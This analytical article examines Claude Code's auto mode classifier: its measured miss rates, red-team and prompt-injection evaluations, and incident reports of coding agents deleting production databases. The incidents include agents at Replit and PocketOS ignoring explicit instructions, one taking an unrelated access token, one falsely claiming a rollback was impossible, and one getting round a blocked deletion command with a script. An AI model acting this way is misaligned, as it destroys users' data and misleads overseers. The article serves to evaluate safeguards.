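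| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and auto mode judged the same commands, so neither had an easier set. The testers stopped 143 commands and auto mode stopped 937. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, hardly more than auto mode alone. The totals alone don't show this overlap, since testers who stopped 143 commands could have caught all 116.

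Chance can't explain the gap. The testers and auto mode disagreed about 806 commands, and if they had been equally good, each would have been right on about half of them. The testers also did worse on the commands that auto mode missed, refusing 5 percent of them and 15 percent of the rest, so some commands were probably harder for both. A person who saw only a few unusual prompts might be a better backup, but the experiment didn't test that.

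### Attention over a session

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Habituation would produce this pattern. But testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 of them, in which case part of the drop came from a change in who was still answering prompts. The researchers could rule this out by giving everyone the same number of prompts and choosing at random where the dangerous command appeared.

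Even early on, testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. If they had kept refusing commands at their early rate, they would have refused about 180 instead of 143. Shorter sessions or regular breaks would therefore not solve most of the problem. Some testers may already have had a habit of approving everything, and others may have read the command without understanding what it would do.

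### How far the result carries to real work

The testers had less reason to read the prompts carefully than developers at work, especially those whose agents can reach a company's live database. They had nothing to lose in a test environment and could reasonably assume that the study wouldn't let them do real harm. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

The planted commands may also have been easier for auto mode to catch than dangerous commands in real work, which often look like sensible next steps. The planted commands replaced whatever the agent had proposed, so they probably had little to do with the tester's request. Auto mode checks whether the user authorised an action, and an unrelated destructive command easily fails that check.

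Since each tester faced only one such command, the experiment can't show how much testers differed. The result would be the same whether everyone caught about one dangerous command in seven, or 13.6 percent of testers caught all of them and the rest caught none. In the second case, a small group of careful people would give up a very good check if they switched to auto mode.

The experiment also measures only how often dangerous commands were missed, so a system that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent despite being useless. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands or how often auto mode would have blocked them in the same sessions. It doesn't list the dangerous commands or say how many different ones there were. If the study reused a handful of them, auto mode's 89 percent is based on much less evidence than 1,053 cases would suggest.

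Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to justify a change to a product it sells, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode's result. It is hard to believe that developers in general would do that, though one who is changing a production system and reading every line quite possibly could.

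### How auto mode decides

The classifier compares each action it checks with a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, and finally what the user asked for. When Anthropic described the system in March, it had more than twenty block rules in four groups. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. The exceptions were narrow. One allowed the agent to install software packages that the project already listed. By default, the classifier treated only the project the agent was working in as trusted, but a company could add its own servers and storage.

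Anthropic tested the classifier with different amounts of information. It caught fewer unauthorised actions when it could also read the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Showing it the user's messages and the tool calls was a compromise between the two.

An agent can also hand part of a job to another agent, which would treat the first agent's instructions as the user's. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, when it can still compare the task with the user's own words, and reviews the work at the end.

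In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, but the agent chose a login role with full administrative control over the cloud account. Auto mode, which checks for this kind of mismatch, blocked the action.

Some of the rules now also protect code review. According to Anthropic's documentation from November, auto mode by default stops the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving its own pull request, or turning off automatic tests. It also stops the agent from starting another agent that has neither human approval nor a sandbox. These rules can't ensure that the person who approves a pull request has read it carefully.

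### Error rates on real actions

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to the wrong place.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overstepping missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
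| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower second pass cut false alarms from about 850 to 40, but also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove. A false alarm usually does little harm, since the agent can try another way.

Auto mode therefore missed 17 percent of the dangerous actions in March and 11 percent in the August experiment. Part of this difference could be chance, because the March test had only 52 dangerous actions, of which auto mode missed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic had also strengthened the classifier between the two tests.

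The cases also differed. In the real ones, the agent was trying to help and had often received an instruction that sounded like permission. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated the user's instruction as consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A planted command is less likely to come with an instruction that could be mistaken for consent.

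The 52 cases can't show how auto mode compares with people. They came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude every dangerous action that nobody noticed. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for someone using bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action.

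### Results from outside evaluators

The least favourable result comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Code on 128 tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the resulting actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (confidence interval 74 to 87 percent).

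Part of the problem was that the classifier doesn't check file edits inside the project, which made up 37 percent of the 253 actions in the tasks that changed something. But even among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70 percent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32 percent of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues say that they tested a different kind of workload and that their results don't contradict Anthropic's figures. They chose difficult cases on purpose and tested the version from early spring. Still, vague instructions are common in ordinary work, as in the earlier example of the old branches. The 19 percent that auto mode caught here is not comparable to the 13.6 percent that people caught in August, because the August commands were clearly dangerous. Giving the same unclear tasks to human reviewers would show whether auto mode's advantage holds when the danger is less obvious.

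Anthropic also paid for two tests of deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7 percent figure does not describe ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

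Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

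It is hard to tell from these results how much auto mode adds, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. The benefit of an automated check is easier to see in Codex, where the attack success rate fell by more than two-thirds. The comparison between the companies may already be out of date, since OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

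None of the 720 attempted attacks succeeded. That is a strong result, but the true success rate for these kinds of attack could still be as high as about 0.4 percent, even if every attempt counts as independent evidence. If repeating a scenario adds nothing new, there are only 72 independent cases and the limit is about 4 percent. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. He also pointed out that auto mode missed 11 percent of the commands in the main experiment.

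### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

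Unlike the experiment with paid testers, these results come from real work. But the percentages describe flagged sessions, not all sessions, and the safety system may flag one mode more often than the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 63 involved serious harm. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares involving serious harm would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the modes were equally safe.

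Developers also choose the mode to suit the job. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto says he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. If many developers do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm. Differences in session length could instead make manual approval look safer, because a long session in auto mode gives the agent more chances to do damage.

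Many developers in manual mode have saved broad allow-rules, so some of the harmful actions may never have triggered a prompt. Auto mode suspends those rules, which could partly explain its lower rate of harm. A manual mode that also suspended them might do better than the one Anthropic measured.

### Output and interruptions

Anthropic reports that people who use auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25 percent more pull requests. But these users chose auto mode, and developers with a lot of routine work or a strong interest in agents would be more likely to choose it. The figure doesn't show how much they produced before they switched, or how well anyone reviewed the extra code.

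According to Vorwerck, Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This is largely because the prompts were removed, and doesn't mean Claude completes nine times as much work. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro described an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. He usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. At Gusto, the classifier refused at least one action in about 10 percent of sessions, but that figure doesn't measure whether it refused the right ones.

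These customers, whom Anthropic chose to promote the feature, still kept some decisions for themselves. The Nuro engineer goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

### How auto mode became the default

At first, developers had to seek out auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on March 24 as a preview for Team plans and recommended using it in isolated environments. An administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Anthropic made it available to all Claude Code users on July 10.

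On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and Anthropic stopped charging users on those plans for the classifier's work. Enterprise customers and those who reach Claude through a cloud provider at first had to turn auto mode on themselves. On September 19, Anthropic introduced a version of the classifier with no extra charge for these customers. By September 28, when the cloud engineer Aleinikov published *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026), a new release had made auto mode their default too.

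Anthropic's documentation lists some exceptions. Organisations that use its settings for the American health privacy law, HIPAA, still start in manual mode. Sessions that a script starts without selecting a mode also start in manual mode, and Claude Code then refuses any action that would need approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. Administrators can turn auto mode off.

On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps the following week, again starting with the Pro, Max and Team plans. It had tested auto mode on coding, and the evidence it published in August applies only to Claude Code. Anthropic has kept human approval for some actions. Claude Duet, an assistant it launched the same month that can send messages and buy things, asks the user before sensitive actions, according to CNA's *Anthropic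 unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*.

Other vendors offer similar checks. In Codex's "Approve for me" setting, a model reviews actions that need access beyond the sandbox, and Qwen Code has an auto mode much like Claude Code's, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026). Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Codex's reviewer can read the agent's messages and open relevant files, such as a test script, before it decides. Codex's first barrier is the sandbox, whereas Claude Code's auto mode works with or without one.

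### What the new default does to developers' control

A developer who installed Claude Code on August 13 had to approve most commands, while one who installed it two days later could give the agent far more autonomy without deciding to. Vonk (2026) wrote in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it." He had switched to auto mode himself in June, but regarded that as his own choice and responsibility.

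Besides removing prompts, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. A question such as "Do you mean the local branches or the ones on the server?" might have prevented the mistake in the earlier example. Without it, the developer may depend on the classifier to detect that the instruction was vague.

Anthropic can also change what the agent may do after a developer has accepted the default. In March, the rules blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch. By November, according to the documentation, auto mode allowed this by default unless the content of the push broke another rule. Many other rules had become stricter, and a project can still protect its main branch on the server. But a developer who learned the rules in March and didn't read the later documentation would be wrong about what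 the agent could do.

The case for the new default is that the old one protected people much less than it seemed to. In the experiment, testers let 910 dangerous commands through and auto mode let through 116. At those rates, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to get the same number through. The ratio would be smaller for developers who pay more attention or give vaguer instructions, but auto mode could do much worse than it did in the experiment and still be better than a person who approves everything.

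Auto mode means less autonomy and more checking for developers who used to run the agent in bypass mode, but the new default doesn't automatically apply to them. A developer who saved bypass mode as their own default may see one prompt suggesting a change, and one who starts each session with the bypass flag continues as before. Anthropic moved only those developers who had never changed the original setting without asking them, including any who read their prompts carefully. They can return to manual approval with a keystroke if they know they need to.

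Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Developers who see approval prompts only for that kind of work would answer far fewer of them and might read them more carefully. But developers who never learn which mode is active won't follow the advice.

Pro, Max and Team users moved to auto mode in August, several weeks before the other customers. Anthropic could also measure the effect of the change by comparing how harm per session changed in each group over those weeks, counting all sessions and not only the flagged ones. Company customers differ from individual subscribers, but the comparison would not depend on which developers had chosen auto mode themselves.

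## What incident reports show about missing safeguards

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment couldn't do any harm, but incident reports from Replit, Amazon, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS describe agents deleting live systems or data. The agents used access that someone had given them or had left within their reach.

### Repeated instructions at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online platform for creating and running software. The agent deleted the app's live database even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

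The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. Lemkin told it 11 times not to change anything, according to the Japanese technology site @IT, but it could still write to the production database. The agent reportedly treated re-creating the tables as the cleanest fix for a problem. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in the development environment had deleted production data, and said this should never be possible.

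The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion with a rollback, but he managed to recover the data manually. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's answer if he had known then what he now knows about AI's false statements.

Masad announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically, improve rollbacks and add a mode for planning without changing anything. The separation deals most directly with the cause, because an agent in development that has no access to production can't delete live data even if it ignores every instruction.

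### A misconfigured role at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let the company's Kiro agent make changes to a system that customers use to track their cloud costs. Kiro decided the best solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times, which cited four people familiar with the matter.

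In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error" and misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions. That region was in mainland China. Amazon also said that no customers contacted it about the interruption.

Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. The engineers also went ahead without a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required.

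In its rebuttal, Amazon didn't dispute that Kiro deleted the environment or that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon is right that a person with the same access rights could have done the same damage, but it is much less clear that an engineer would have deleted a live environment to solve the problem. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. It also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions.

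Accounts of a second, earlier outage conflict. Employees told the Financial Times that it involved another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

After the December outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. Peer review still depends on someone's attention, but the reviewer may notice something that the engineer working with the agent missed.

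### An agreed deletion at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. On February 26, 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes them according to configuration files and records what it manages in a state file.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev recounts that Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing systems and began to create duplicates. Claude Code was in bypass mode, and some duplicates already existed when he stopped it.

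In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the developer said he had told Claude to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him a list first. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer. He didn't notice that Claude had unpacked it into the working folder. When Claude suggested that a single `terraform destroy` command would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one, he agreed.

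The state file now described the course platform, so the command deleted its servers, network and database, with two and a half years of students' work. AWS deleted the automatic backups along with the database.

A permission prompt might not have saved the database. Grigorev had seen Claude's proposal in ordinary language and thought it made sense, so a prompt containing only the command would have added no information. He needed to see which systems the command would delete. Terraform normally shows such a list and waits for confirmation, but Grigorev describes it as an auto-approve command, which skips that step. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced a month later, might also have allowed the command, since he had agreed to it.

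AWS found a database copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get faster help, he had upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 percent to his bill. He had feared that the data was gone, which would have been a permanent loss for the older courses.

Afterwards, he stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, turned on deletion protection and moved the state file to shared storage. He also set up backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, an automatic process restored the latest database backup to a new database and ran a query to check that it worked.

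### A forgotten token at PocketOS

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. He writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that on April 24, 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is meant for testing. The agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

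To delete the volume, the agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete data. Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the volume, which contained the production database, within nine seconds and without requiring confirmation.

Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's rules both prohibited destructive actions that nobody had requested. As at Replit, these were only instructions, and the token gave the agent enough access to violate them.

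The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's account of the incident.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious. He also says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. But on the Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

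Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the API offered no such delay. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on April 13. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the company added the 48-hour delay to the API after the PocketOS incident. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also delayed the deletion of backups.

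### Harm without hostile intent

These agents caused damage without a hostile goal. Anthropic calls one common pattern overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Besides the deleted branches and the uploaded access token, Anthropic's internal incident log includes an attempt to change the structure of a production database by running migrations.

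Anthropic distinguishes overstepping from an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by assuming a shared system is a test system. One example could involve both. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In a clearer case of overstepping, an agent retried a failed deployment with an option that skipped the safety check.

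At Replit, Amazon and DataTalks.Club, agents chose to delete and rebuild systems or data, or to delete everything at once, instead of making a smaller repair. This is often quick and harmless in a test environment but can be disastrous in production, so an agent that can't reliably tell the two apart shouldn't have access to both.

The agents' own explanations are weak evidence of why they acted. When Crane asked for one, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a model generates such an answer in response to a question, and it may not describe what led to the action. The Replit agent's false claim about the rollback is a good reason for caution. Records of the commands an agent ran and the access it used are more reliable.

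### What each safeguard depends on

| Safeguard | What it depends on | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The agent's compliance | Agents at Replit and PocketOS acted against instructions |
| Permission prompt | The user's attention and understanding | Grigorev had turned prompts off and agreed to the deletion |
| Restricted credentials | Correct setup beforehand | The Kiro engineer's role and the PocketOS token allowed too much |
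| Tested backup | Separate storage and regular checks | Grigorev's backups disappeared with the database, and he hadn't fully tested how to restore them |

Restricted credentials and tested backups don't depend on the agent following instructions or on the user paying attention while it works. Someone has to set them up properly, but they can do this before the agent starts. They can test the credentials by trying an action the login should forbid, and the backups by restoring one to an empty database.

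An agent whose login can't reach production can still damage whatever the login does reach. A backup can restore a deleted database, but it can't undo the leak of an access token, and someone has to cancel the token. @IT describes a case from December 2025 in which Claude Code, asked to tidy the packages in an old project, deleted the user's home directory, including stored passwords. A sandbox that confined the agent to the project folder would have prevented this.

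Limiting access also works better than blocking particular commands. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev recalls a post about a developer who blocked a deletion command in Codex. The agent wrote a Python script that deleted the files instead. The story is second-hand, but the weakness is real, because there are many ways to delete a file. Deletion protection has a similar weakness if the agent's login lets it turn the protection off.

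### What incident reports leave out

Nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so incident reports can't show how often agents cause harm. Ten publicised deletions would mean a much higher risk if they came from ten thousand sessions than from ten million. Anthropic's harm figures for flagged sessions don't provide the missing count either.

Incident reports also make every safeguard look bad, because a safeguard that works is rarely reported. Written instructions failed to prevent deletions at Replit and PocketOS, but they may have prevented many others. The reports show that instructions can fail with serious consequences, but not how often they fail.

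Press attention doesn't necessarily match the harm an incident causes. The story about Kiro spent seven hours at the top of Techmeme, a technology news site, according to GeekWire. The Financial Times itself said that a 15-hour AWS outage two months earlier was far more severe and took customers' apps and websites offline.

Smaller losses may appear only on a support forum. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reported asking an agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 MB of backups, and left an empty one in its place. The customer marked the thread as solved without a public reply from Railway. Other developers who lose a day's work may tell nobody, particularly if they approved the command.

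Incident databases inherit these gaps and can add errors. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes Kiro as making "unauthorized changes" in its AI-generated summary, but the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed it to make certain changes. The difference determines whether the missing safeguard was one to stop an agent from exceeding its permissions or one to stop an engineer from granting too many.

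First-hand accounts give more detail, but their writers also have their own interests. Crane had contacted lawyers and blamed Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab used Railway's account of the incident to promote the company's other tools for agents. Grigorev's account is unusually useful because he describes his own mistakes. Fortune (2026) traced his accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but his account shows that he also overruled a warning, turned off prompts and agreed to the deletion.

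### Whether the changes lasted

All four incidents led to tighter controls, at least at first. Replit and Railway changed their products, which can protect customers who never heard of the accidents. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, one person had added another kind of backup after reading Crane's post. Such reactions may not be typical, since in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of incidents did not approve actions more carefully.

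Amazon tightened controls again after outages on its shopping site in March 2026. NDTV reports that the company announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of its most important systems, which required engineers to document changes and get two reviews before deployment. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers also needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

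The reset is therefore only weak evidence that Amazon restricted its agents. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved AI, and in that one an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called the new practices temporary and said Amazon would also invest in more durable safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. A 90-day reset announced in March would have ended around June. News reports from the start of the reset can't show whether the durable safeguards were ready by then or whether teams returned to their old practices. Amazon could answer this by publishing how many changes to those systems received two reviews before,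 during and after the reset.

Grigorev's two accounts give a rare but incomplete view of what one developer did after an accident. Soon afterward, he was considering separate AWS accounts for development and production at his new site. By the time of the interview, he had kept everything in one AWS account to avoid the extra work and cost, and accepted that an agent might still be able to reach production. He had kept deletion protection, separate Terraform projects and independent backups, but he didn't say whether he still ran every destructive command himself. Manual checks like that are probably harder to keep up than deletion protection, because a developer has to turn deletion protection off deliberately but can gradually stop reading Terraform's plans without deciding to.
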